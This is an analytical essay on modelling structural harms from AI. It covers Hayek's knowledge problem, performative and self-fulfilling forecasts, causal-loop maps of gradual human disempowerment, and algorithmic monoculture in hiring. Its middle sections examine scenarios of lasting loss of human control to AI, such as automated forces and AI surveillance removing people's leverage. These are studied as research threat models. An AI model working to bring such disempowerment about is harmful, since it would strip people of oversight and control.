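Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run two of its branches. All three invest effort, and they share the proceeds according to what each would add to the possible combinations of partners. The number λ is how many times more productive a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both branches together. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that effort's productivity that would remain without headquarters.

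If headquarters owns the cafés, a manager's incentive to invest includes a term proportional to λ/6. If the managers own them, the corresponding figure is 1/6 + α/2, where α/2 reflects what a manager could earn alone if negotiations failed. Central ownership is therefore sure to produce more when

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

This assumes that headquarters can use what the managers know. If knowledge of local customers stays in each manager's head, headquarters gains nothing from owning a café whose manager has left. Then λ no longer affects the comparison, and local ownership does better, as Hayek would have expected. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, λ affects it again.

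Processing capacity has a similar effect. In a version with N branches, of which headquarters can handle only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 branches and α at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 12 if headquarters can handle ten branches, but only about 1.2 if it can handle them all.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to Walmart, which began linking its stores by satellite in 1987. Headquarters staff, instead of store managers, came to decide what each store would stock. Walmart could require its stores to report every sale, but nobody who models a whole society has that power. Firms with such data also have commercial reasons to keep it private. AI may therefore help companies learn about their workers and customers without helping outsiders measure the effects on those people.

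In the café model, gathering the knowledge also changes what a researcher might want to measure. A manager who does not own the café and has no knowledge that headquarters lacks has nothing to bargain with, and so has less reason to learn what customers want. The model shows this without using facts about any actual café or estimating λ or α for anyone, so it is better evidence that AI could centralise an economy than that it will. Hayek approved of this kind of mathematics, which describes when a pattern arises without needing those details.

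Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI may struggle with rare situations and unusual preferences, but they expect these exceptions to shrink. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, objects that headquarters also has tacit knowledge, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains. If AI makes that knowledge transferable, a café owner may no longer need to belong to a chain. Goldfarb also questions whether a model of one organisation supports conclusions about Hayek and command economies. Moving knowledge between a firm and its branches, in either direction, does not make it public.

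According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein denies that AI can overcome the knowledge problem. He argues that AI will struggle as central planners did because it does not have enough data. For example, whether two people fall in love may depend on that morning's weather and on events in their childhoods, and nobody could collect everything relevant. But he concedes that a powerful AI with rich data might give an accurate range of probabilities even for a complex system.

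For structural harms, that concession may matter more than the example. Sunstein also says that AI cannot predict a coin toss, but a structural harm is more like a change in the share of heads over a thousand tosses. Unlike coins, though, people influence one another, so their choices may not average out in the same way, which is why Hayek distinguished markets from gases.

In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi describe language models, like markets and bureaucracies before them, as coarse summaries of a society too large for anyone to know in detail. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues call such summaries "lossy", meaning that they are incomplete and selective and that nobody can recover the original from them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, central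 banks watched a few key variables, which looked stable while trouble built up in the housing market.

Information left out of a summary can still affect the result. Farrell and Shalizi cite mathematical work which found that its effects appear as random noise at best, and otherwise as systematic error. Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse descriptions of cellular automata were exact, but summaries of a society are not guaranteed to be.

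Summaries can also favour some people over others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into broad grades so buyers would not have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators could then mix good grain with worse until the blend just qualified for a better grade, at the farmers' expense. Statistics on AI could hide similar differences. A labour survey that counts everyone who uses AI at work as one group would not distinguish a clerk who directs the software from one who has to follow its instructions.

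Farrell and Shalizi expect AI summaries to have their own omissions, so anyone who relies on them needs to check what is missing and whom that affects. They think that nobody can predict the social consequences of AI, but that researchers can map them as they happen.

### What prediction contests have found

Contests show how much predictions can improve with more data and better methods. Salganik and colleagues ran the Fragile Families Challenge and published its results in 2020 as *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The challenge used data from a long-running study of American families, many of them with unmarried parents. The 160 teams received almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering each child's life from birth to age nine. They also received some of the outcomes from age 15 and had to predict the rest.

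The six outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and any eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The organisers scored the entries by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average for every family. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four.

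The Regulatory Review describes the result as only slightly better than chance. Salganik and colleagues instead compared the best entries with a simple statistical model that used four variables. The entries barely beat it, so thousands of extra facts about each family had added very little.

These scores concern individual families. A forecaster might predict the eviction rate well without being able to tell which families will be evicted, so the contest is weak evidence that patterns can't be predicted. Its results do fit Hayek's view that the decisive facts are often missing from the data. Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They separated errors due to unmeasured or future events from errors due to too few cases to learn from, and concluded that many life outcomes should be hard to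 predict even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

Larger records help predict some outcomes. Savcisens and colleagues trained a model on Danish registers covering millions of people, and it predicted early deaths better than existing methods (*Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, 2024). The model could learn to predict deaths because the state records each one with a date, but no register records the loss of trust or judgement.

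AI has also become much better at forecasting public events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) describes a contest that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran on questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

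The tie shows that AI can match skilled people on contest questions, but these differ from questions about diffuse harm. Whoever writes a contest question specifies the event, the deadline and how to decide the answer. Forecasters can look up how often similar events have happened, and they learn from their scores within months. But people have not agreed on what would show that citizens had lost influence over their government, and the evidence could take decades to arrive. Contest forecasters can also draw on news reports, prices and polls, which condense what many scattered people know, while few such summaries exist for political influence or human judgement.

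Researchers could break a diffuse harm into narrower questions that have answers, such as whether law firms will hire a fifth fewer graduates in 2030 than in 2026. This would make pattern predictions easier to test. But Hayek's warning would apply, because the people writing the questions would be tempted to ask about whatever official statistics already cover.

Questions about policy are harder to settle. A forecaster can estimate labour's share of a country's income in 2035 with and without a tax on AI profits. But the country will either adopt the tax or not, so the forecaster can check only one estimate against what happens. The ranking depends on the difference between the two estimates.

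## What happens when people react to the model?

If a respected institute forecast that labour's share of income would fall to 40% by 2035, some unions, employers and ministers would act on the forecast, and the share might then fall faster or not fall at all. This effect is called reflexivity. Mathematical work since 1954 has shown that public forecasts about society can still be correct, although some sceptics conclude from reflexivity that they cannot. The proofs assume that people react to forecasts in a stable way, which is doubtful in the case of AI.

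### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) tells a story about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals ruin it. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make the belief true. This does not happen in astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Merton also mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because people respond to it.

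Merton applied the idea mainly to racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that they broke strikes. Thousands of Black workers, shut out of many other jobs, did take strikers' places, and the unionists treated this as proof. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton noted that Black strikebreaking had almost disappeared in industries whose unions had begun to admit Black members.

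A forecast can come true because people act on it, even if the model behind it was wrong. A law firm that expects AI to replace junior lawyers may stop training them, and after a few years those lawyers may be less useful than the software. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which workers neglect their own skills.

### Policies that change people's decisions

A model can fail for a related reason even if the public has never heard of it. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that governments cannot compare policies using statistical relations estimated from past data. Those relations result from decisions people made under the old policy. People decide partly by what they expect, and a new policy gives them reason to expect something different, so the relations change with the policy. Economists now call this the Lucas critique.

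Lucas's best-known example concerns inflation. Past data seemed to show that higher inflation went with higher output and employment, and many economists inferred that a government could keep employment high by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas offered another explanation. A seller who sees the price of her own goods rise cannot tell at once whether demand for them has grown or all prices are rising, so she produces somewhat more in case it is the former. In simplified form,

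output above its trend = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose k is 0.5 and people have grown used to inflation of 2%. In a year when inflation is 4%, output is 1% above trend, and an economist who plots many such years will find a reliable trade-off. But if the government then aims for 4% every year, people come to expect 4%, and the extra output disappears. More erratic inflation can also lower k, because sellers then attribute more of any price rise to inflation and respond less.

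AI regulators could make the same mistake. Suppose a survey finds that companies where an employee signs off each AI decision make half as many errors as companies without sign-off. The companies with sign-off may have introduced it because they had experts with time to do it properly. If a law made sign-off compulsory, other companies might give the job to whoever was cheapest, and their error rate might hardly change.

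The Lucas critique mainly threatens the use of models to rank policies. Lucas thought existing models forecast well over short periods because forecasters kept adjusting them to recent data. He also thought that if the government announced a policy as a clear rule that people understood, economists could work out how people would adapt and so predict its effects. But his method requires past data on how people adapted to earlier changes of rule, and AI regulation has a short history.

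### Models that traders use

MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, studied a model of option prices that changed the market it described. An option is a contract giving its holder the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a set price. Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published the model in 1973, and the first modern options exchange opened in Chicago the same year.

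At first, option prices matched the model only roughly, but the fit improved rapidly during the 1970s. MacKenzie attributes this both to market conditions moving closer to the model's assumptions and to traders using the model to find options that were cheap or expensive relative to others. By buying the cheap ones and selling the expensive ones, traders reduced the gaps between market prices and the model's prices.

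The fit worsened sharply after the stock market crash of October 1987 and did not recover. Portfolio insurance, an application of option theory that aims to limit how far an investment's value can fall, may have made the crash worse, though MacKenzie considers it impossible to determine by how much. "Performativity" is the general term for the part that models and theories play in the processes they describe. *Counterperformativity*, by MacKenzie and Bamford, describes cases where using a model undermines the model's own assumptions, and portfolio insurance would be one of them if it did worsen the crash.

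MacKenzie does not think that every model can make itself true. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that doubled every price, traders who relied on the formula would have lost money and stopped using it. But he points out that a model built into software or a standard procedure can affect people who doubt it or do not know it exists. For example, if insurers used a model of AI risk to set premiums, companies would rearrange their work to score well on it, whatever they thought of it.

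Together these arguments suggest that publishing a model of an AI harm helps cause or prevent that harm. A company that sees a causal map of a race between AI companies may conclude that it is in one. A simulation of mass unemployment may lead to a law that prevents it. In both cases, the model describes society as it was before anyone saw the model. This is a serious objection to using models to make predictions or rank policies, but, like Kauffman's argument about unforeseen inventions, it doesn't invalidate using them to demonstrate a mechanism.

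### Why a correct public forecast can exist

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) writes that Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a public forecast can defeat itself. Two papers answered this argument in 1954. Herbert Simon studied how polls affect elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied how price forecasts affect a market. Both papers showed that a forecaster can allow for the public's reaction.

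*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out conditions under which a forecast can be correct even though people react to it. If P is the published forecast and R(P) is the outcome after people react, the forecast is correct when R(P) = P. At least one such forecast exists if R is bounded, meaning the outcome stays within fixed limits, and continuous, meaning a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

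The reason is easiest to see for a share, which must lie between 0 and 1. The actual share cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. So as the forecast rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the actual share starts at or above it and ends at or below it, and the two must be equal somewhere along the way. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both 1954 papers used, extends the idea to forecasts of many quantities at once.

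The proof fails without continuity. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an outcome that is 0 whenever the forecast is ½ or more and 1 whenever it is lower, so every forecast is wrong. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows that unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

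### Finding the correct forecast by trial and error

The 1954 proofs show that a correct forecast exists but do not give a practical way to find it. Perdomo and three co-authors took up that problem in machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Practitioners usually respond to such changes by refitting the model whenever new data arrive.

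Suppose a forecaster announces each year the share p of firms that will hand important decisions to AI. With no forecast, 80% of firms would do so. But high forecasts alarm customers and regulators, and firms hold back:

actual share = 0.8 − 0.5p.

A forecast of 0.8 would be correct if kept private, but publishing it lowers the actual share to 0.4. If the forecaster then publishes each year's result as the next year's forecast, the forecasts run 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and converge on 0.533, where forecast and outcome agree. The distance from 0.533 halves every year.

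Now suppose that firms react three times as strongly:

actual share = 1.3 − 1.5p,

where any result below 0 counts as 0 and any result above 1 counts as 1. A forecast of 0.52 would be correct. But a forecaster who starts at 0.6 goes on to announce 0.4, 0.7, 0.25 and 0.925, and then swings between 0 and 1 for ever. Each correction overshoots the right answer by more than the last.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for refitting to work. They call a model performatively stable if refitting it to the data that result from its own use leaves it unchanged. Let ε be the most that outcomes can shift for each unit of change in the model. Refitting converges to a single stable model if

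ε < γ/β,

where γ measures how sharply the penalty for errors curves and β limits how quickly its slope can change. When a forecaster predicts one number and uses the squared error as the penalty, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. It is 0.5 in the first example and 1.5 in the second.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) relaxes this condition by showing that refitting converges for a broader class of problems if it also uses data from earlier rounds. In the second example, announcing the average of the last two results is enough. After 0.6 and 0.4, the next forecasts are 0.55, 0.59, 0.45, 0.52, 0.57 and 0.48, and they gradually settle around 0.52.

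Perdomo's 2025 paper drops the continuity assumption. If forecasters may choose partly at random, an algorithm can always learn from samples to make forecasts that match outcomes on average, even if the reaction is unknown and full of jumps. In the case where every forecast is wrong, for instance, a forecaster could randomly announce 0.49 half the time and 0.5 otherwise. The outcome is 1 after every 0.49 and 0 after every 0.5, so the average forecast almost equals the average outcome. But someone who hears "about a half" each time learns nothing about which outcome will occur. Perdomo acknowledges this weakness and proves that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of this kind while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

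A stable model can also be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that refitting sometimes converges to the model with the largest average error, when each model's error is measured on the outcomes as that model has affected them.

Minimising that error directly can also favour a forecast that differs from the true chance, as a variation on a coin-tossing example from the 2020 paper shows. Suppose the chance that a company replaces its call centre is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% then matches the true chance. A forecast of about 83% has a lower average squared error, even though the true chance is then only 77%. The higher forecast leads more companies to make the likelier choice, which makes outcomes less uncertain. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) studies the bias that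 can arise from minimising error in this way.

### How people would react to forecasts about AI

The 1954 theorems refute the claim that reflexivity makes correct public forecasts impossible in principle, but they are much less useful for making one. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and so may never find the correct forecast even if it exists.

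Refitting avoids the need to know R in advance, but R has to stay the same while the forecaster learns. Perdomo and colleagues make this assumption explicit by requiring that a model produce the same distribution of data whenever it is used. They tested their method on real credit records but had to write the formula for how loan applicants would react, because the records did not show their reactions.

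The method can still work when change is slow. If the 0.8 in the first example rose by 0.05 a year, the yearly forecasts would end up only about three points too low. A change in how strongly firms react is more damaging, because it can turn a process that settles into one that swings more and more widely. Firms may well react differently after AI systems improve, a scandal breaks or a new law takes effect, and any of these could happen between annual forecasts. After a lasting loss of human control, there would be no further rounds in which to correct the model.

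Even the direction of the reaction is uncertain. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Companies could be either. If they read a forecast that most firms will hand decisions to AI, some may advertise human service and others may hurry to adopt AI so as not to fall behind.

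If most firms are trackers, more than one forecast may be correct. Suppose a forecaster predicts that 20% of firms will hand over decisions to AI. This reassures managers, and 20% do. If the forecaster had predicted 80%, managers would have feared being left behind, and 80% would have done so. The forecaster can't choose between these predictions on accuracy, although they lead to very different societies.

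### Warnings that prevent the harm

A warning should be judged by its effects rather than its accuracy. In the first example, the accurate forecast of 0.533 leaves more than half of firms handing decisions to AI. The forecast of 0.8 is badly wrong, but it reduces the share to 0.4, which is better if the goal is to keep decisions with people. Perdomo notes that designers of prediction systems can likewise optimize for better outcomes instead of more accurate predictions. Someone then has to decide which outcomes are better, and a forecaster who exaggerates on purpose will lose the trust that made the warning effective.

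Forecasters can warn more honestly by saying what will happen if nobody changes course. "Without new safeguards, 80% of firms will hand over these decisions" remains reasonable if safeguards follow and the share falls to 40%. But a forecaster who was simply mistaken can also claim that safeguards changed the outcome. To tell a successful warning from a false alarm, researchers would need to check whether firms that heard the warning changed their plans, and whether similar firms that had not heard it did what the model predicted.

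## What do causal maps of society leave out?

Whoever draws a causal map of society has to decide what to leave out. One recent critic argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out the ways people fight back. Causal maps do seem to avoid much of the trouble that scattered knowledge causes for forecasters, because drawing the arrows requires no measurement. But even a map with nothing missing may not show whether a harm will grow or die away, since the same arrows can describe both.

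### Choosing what goes on the map

Companies that profit from AI can lobby for looser rules and so profit more. Anyone extending this loop into a map of society must first decide which parts of society to include. Kulveit and colleagues include the economy, culture and states, and say they could have made similar arguments about research or law. Kasirzadeh instead chooses economic, political and military subsystems.

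The boundary of a map affects which remedies a reader can see. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI partly because rival governments do. On a map of one country, the rivals are an outside pressure that nothing on the map can reduce. A map of two countries can show how each one's adoption pushes the other to adopt more, and it can include a treaty that slows both.

The mapmaker also has to choose a variable to represent human influence. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while they control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. A map built around household income would show relative disempowerment as an improvement. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. But a company whose directors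 approve whatever the software recommends might still record those decisions as human.

What a variable's name is taken to mean can reverse the effect of a loop. Suppose a hospital's AI makes several widely reported errors, and the map has an arrow from errors to lower "trust". If the word means trust in AI, patients rely on AI less and fewer errors follow, so the loop is balancing. If it means trust in hospitals, patients may turn to a chatbot at home, which can lead to more errors, so the loop is reinforcing. Kasirzadeh's scenario involves distrust of both governments and messages that AI could have faked, which need not have the same effects. "Agency" is also ambiguous, since an AI assistant may help people get more done while leaving them less say in what they do.

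### The case that the maps omit resistance

*Why do we need social singularity?*, by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe feedback as "exclusively" making risks worse. In both accounts, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička blames technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and society adapts to it. Jedlička also argues that dividing society into interacting systems tends to hide the people who organise and come into conflict.

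Causal maps of society leave out how people interpret events. People respond to what they believe AI is doing, which may differ from what it does. If a company lays off staff because of its own bad decisions but the public thinks AI was the cause, people will be angry at AI.

Such beliefs matter more once people organise around them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded protective rules on AI. Jedlička expects stronger resistance, partly because many of the threatened workers are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise. People whose livelihoods depend on AI companies could organise too, and the two groups could come to define themselves by their opposition to each other.

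Institutions also differ between countries, and early choices can be hard to reverse. Britain settled its railway "gauge war" with an act of Parliament in 1846, whereas in the United States the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge displace more than twenty others. Jedlička thinks the European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, may absorb job losses better than the United States, while China's government can control the use of AI and public debate about it more tightly. Several different paths are therefore more likely than the single "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

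The last omission is people's psychological reactions to AI. People may become attached to AI companions and defend them politically. They may also feel that AI limits their freedom and try to win it back, which psychologists call reactance. Jedlička expects both reactions and sees them as a source of backlash and political division.

Jedlička concludes that AI futures will branch, and that the expectation of very advanced AI may disrupt society before such AI exists. Jedlička calls such a disruption a "social singularity" if it is strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. The disruption might stop the technology, or people might ignore the warnings and the technology might arrive anyway.

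The word "exclusively" is too strong, but a weaker form of the criticism holds. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots and rival economic blocs, and she asks in a footnote when negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. Kulveit and colleagues list revolutions among the links between culture, states and the economy, along with a stigma that could stop an industry from recruiting talent. But these forces do little to restrain the harm in either account. In Kasirzadeh's, citizens who resist surveillance provoke more of it, and the riots deepen the collapse.

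Jedlička's argument also combines the claim that resistance will slow disempowerment with the claim that it will make the future less predictable, though the two need different evidence. The examples support the second claim better. The machine-breakers show that people resist new technology, but Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. A strike may persuade an employer to automate sooner, and Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising can entrench the existing order for decades. Adding conflict to the map would therefore add reinforcing loops as well as balancing ones. Jedlička does not offer a procedure for building the scenarios or estimate how likely each branch is.

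### Whether resistance would still work

Kulveit and colleagues respond to the claim that people would resist by arguing that resistance depends on leverage that AI removes. A strike does much less harm to an employer who can replace the strikers with AI. Governments have also had to avoid antagonising their soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt. A government would not have to persuade automated forces, and AI surveillance could help it stop protests before they grew. On this view, the balancing loops exist today but weaken as disempowerment proceeds.

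They also see a danger in protective regulation. If a government regulated AI-made media to shield its citizens from manipulation, it would have more power over what they see and say, which could make it harder for citizens to hold the government to account.

Much therefore depends on whether people mobilise before they lose their leverage. If they mobilise because they expect disempowerment, as Jedlička suggests, they will do so while employers still need staff and governments still need soldiers. If they wait until the harm is obvious, they may have little leverage left. Smuha's point that societal harms tend to appear late supports Kulveit and colleagues. The strikes and protests so far support Jedlička, who nevertheless says they are too small to halt the spread of AI. Neither side estimates how quickly mobilisation grows or leverage declines.

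Because Kulveit and colleagues had written down their loops, Jedlička could name the missing ones, and a defender can name the process that would weaken them. A general warning that AI might erode human control would have been much harder to criticize in such detail.

### Why the direction of an arrow is not enough

Even people who agree on every arrow can disagree about the outcome. Consider a map with two loops. Reliance on AI erodes people's skills, which makes them rely on it more. Reliance also leads to visible failures, which make people rely on it less. Let R be the amount of reliance, *a* the yearly rate at which lost skill increases it, and *b* the yearly rate at which failures reduce it. Then

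rate of change of R = (a − b) × R.

The same map fits both growth and decline in reliance. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.2, reliance doubles in about seven years. If the values are swapped, it halves in that time and keeps falling toward zero.

If the argument about leverage is right, the outcome also depends on the starting point. Suppose an organisation leaves a share R of its decisions to AI, and failures prompt less correction as R rises because fewer people can spot them or object. Let *a* be 0.2 and *b* be 0.3 × (1 − R). The two loops cancel out when R is one third. An organisation that starts below a third gradually takes its decisions back, and one that starts above a third hands over more until AI makes them all. Jedlička's expectation would fit the first organisation, and that of Kulveit and colleagues would fit the second. No one could work out the dividing line from the arrows.

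A map with only reinforcing loops is ambiguous too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a communications failure that delays its own repair by hindering emergency coordination, but notes that reinforcing effects may stay within bounds. If each hour of failure adds half an hour of delay, a ten-hour failure lasts twenty hours in all (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on), but if each hour adds more than an hour, the failure never ends.

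Some authors draw stronger conclusions than the arrows in their causal maps support. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that come to see human deliberation as inefficient and delegate more to AI. People's abilities then waste away until they cannot contest decisions at all, and the loss becomes irreversible. The arrows support the conclusion that people would become less able to object, but whether they would become unable to depends on the size of the effect, which needs separate evidence.

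A causal map on its own therefore does not even demonstrate a mechanism. It proposes one that someone still has to test.

### Two recent maps

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces paths from source to harm for six risks. Its path for gradual loss of control draws on the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. In that path, capable AI becomes widely used and displaces people from paid work, who can then no longer afford basic necessities and lose their autonomy.

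This path helps show where governments could intervene. Because people want capable AI for its benefits, Chin expects the risk to be difficult to manage at the source. Most of the work would have to come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

Chin classifies the risk as non-linear and involving many agents, but describes a path that runs in one direction. The path also passes through poverty, so it misses relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence while staying prosperous. As a precedent, Chin cites the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off US share values. The crash shows that a technology adopted over years can cause a sudden crisis, but it is weak evidence for a lasting loss of control because prices rebounded within half an hour. Chin acknowledges that each path is only one scenario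 and has no probabilities attached.

*Systemic Erosion in Advanced Economies* is a summary of a working paper that Jaffar Humayoon posted on Futurium, a European Commission discussion forum. It is not a statement of Commission policy. The summary lists nine loops, although Humayoon describes one of them as the condition in which the others run at the same time. In the first, companies automate, wages and consumer spending fall, and companies that lose revenue automate further. Other loops involve household debt, public services, schooling, energy costs and dependence on foreign AI providers.

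Humayoon's main claim is that each loop uses up the resources needed to correct the others. For example, a government could support people who lose their jobs, but falling wages would already have reduced its tax revenue. Humayoon therefore wants governments to set up a fund during the second of six stages, when the problems are visible but public finances are still sound. Chin's path does not include the possibility of a remedy running out.

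The stages depend on the loops being strong and arriving in roughly the expected order. The summary lists indicators to watch, such as the ratio of household debt to income, but gives only the direction they should move. It also leaves out some obvious balancing loops. Companies with falling revenue might spend less on AI, and lower wages would make people cheaper to employ. A forum commenter objected that AI exposes weaknesses in European economies that long predate it, and that countries such as South Korea have institutions that partly offset the loops. Humayoon agreed that the general map needs local calibration, which is close to Jedlička's point about institutions.

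The choice of map matters for policy. A state income for everyone would break the path in Chin's map from losing a job to going without necessities. According to Humayoon, the money will run out unless the government saves in advance, and even then the dependence on the state that worries Kulveit and colleagues would remain. Humayoon's final stage is a stagnant economy with weak demand, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think output could grow quickly while less and less of it serves people. Data on growth and household spending could therefore help researchers choose between these two maps.

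### Maps as lists of hypotheses

Many published maps are hard for readers to check. *Strengthening a weak link* (Jalali and Beaulieu, 2023) examined 72 articles that contained causal loop diagrams. Only 44% directly stated their method for producing the diagram, and only 25% fully identified the sources of the individual links. The paper quotes system dynamics researcher John Sterman's warning that a poorly tested diagram may do harm by giving people false confidence.

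Modellers have argued since the 1980s about whether maps are useful without simulation. The System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence* proposes a compromise based on the grades medical researchers give evidence. A simulation can get an A if strong evidence supports both its structure and its behaviour, while a map can get at most a B because nobody can formally test it. But a simulation without good evidence may be no more reliable than a well-developed map, so adding equations to a weak map does not by itself improve it.

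Researchers can still test many of the arrows separately. Some of those in dispute here would become hypotheses like these:

| Hypothesis | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Companies that profit from replacing staff use the money to loosen the rules | Heavily automated industries win no more exemptions than similar industries |
| Job losses that people blame on AI lead to restrictions on it | Regions with many such losses restrict AI no more than other regions |
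| Strikes lose force once AI can do the strikers' work | Unions in those trades still win terms as good as before |
| Falling wages reduce tax revenue faster than governments can replace it | Taxes on profits make up the shortfall |

Studies like these could also show roughly how strong an effect is. With estimates of both *a* and *b*, researchers could calculate whether reliance would grow or shrink while those rates held.

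## Has a formal model revealed a structural harm that informal argument missed?

At least one formal model has revealed such a harm. It describes algorithmic monoculture, in which many employers or lenders use the same algorithm to choose among applicants. Critics had warned that these institutions would all fail together if conditions suddenly changed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that the average quality of decisions can fall even if conditions never change and the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. Later work has set an upper limit on the loss, but nobody has yet measured it in a real labour market.

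### The worry before the theorem

The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farmer plants the same crop. Legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale applied the analogy to lenders, whose increasingly similar methods of scoring borrowers failed together when the economy worsened. The analogy suggests that a shared algorithm improves decisions in normal times but makes a crisis worse. Other critics worried about individual applicants, who might be rejected everywhere if the algorithm scored them poorly. Neither concern gave a reason to doubt that a shared algorithm improves decisions in normal times.

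Kleinberg and Raghavan tested that benefit with a simple model of a hiring market. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. A firm can rely on its own human evaluator or on a ranking from an outside vendor. The human evaluators are equally accurate and make errors independently. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but both firms receive the same one. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates accept every offer.

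### An illustration with three candidates

The numbers in this example are invented. One of three candidates is worth 1 to a firm and the other two are worth 0. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first, second or third with probabilities 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. For the algorithm, the probabilities are 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates. The best candidate is hired unless the algorithm ranks her last, so her chance of being hired is 0.87, and each firm has a 0.435 chance of hiring her.

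If both use human evaluators, the firm that goes first hires her with probability 0.60. Otherwise it takes one of the weak candidates, each equally likely. The other firm then hires her if its own evaluator ranked her first (0.60), or ranked her second behind the person who has just gone (half of 0.25). Those add up to 0.725, so the total chance is

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.725 = 0.89,

or 0.445 for each firm. The same reasoning covers the case where the firms choose differently:

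| A firm's chance of hiring the best candidate | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 0.445 | 0.427 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 0.477 | 0.435 |

Each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it, and the chance that either hires the best candidate falls from 0.89 to 0.87.

The loss arises when the algorithm fails to rank the best candidate first. It then ranks her second only 63% of the time (0.22 out of 0.35), whereas an independent human evaluator would give the remaining firm a 72.5% chance of hiring her. That firm would therefore do better with the human evaluator, even though the algorithm is more accurate overall. But firms have to choose before they know who will go first. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm that adopts it too gains 0.05 if it goes first and loses only about 0.03 if it goes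 second.

If one firm went back to its human evaluator, the chance that one of the two firms hires the best candidate would rise to 0.90, higher than when both use humans. But the chance for the firm that switched would fall from 0.435 to 0.427, and its rival would get all the benefit. The example is therefore a borderline case under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural harm, because one firm could remove the loss by changing its behaviour. The loss persists because neither firm has a reason to change.

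### The theorem and its two conditions

Kleinberg and Raghavan's general result requires two conditions.

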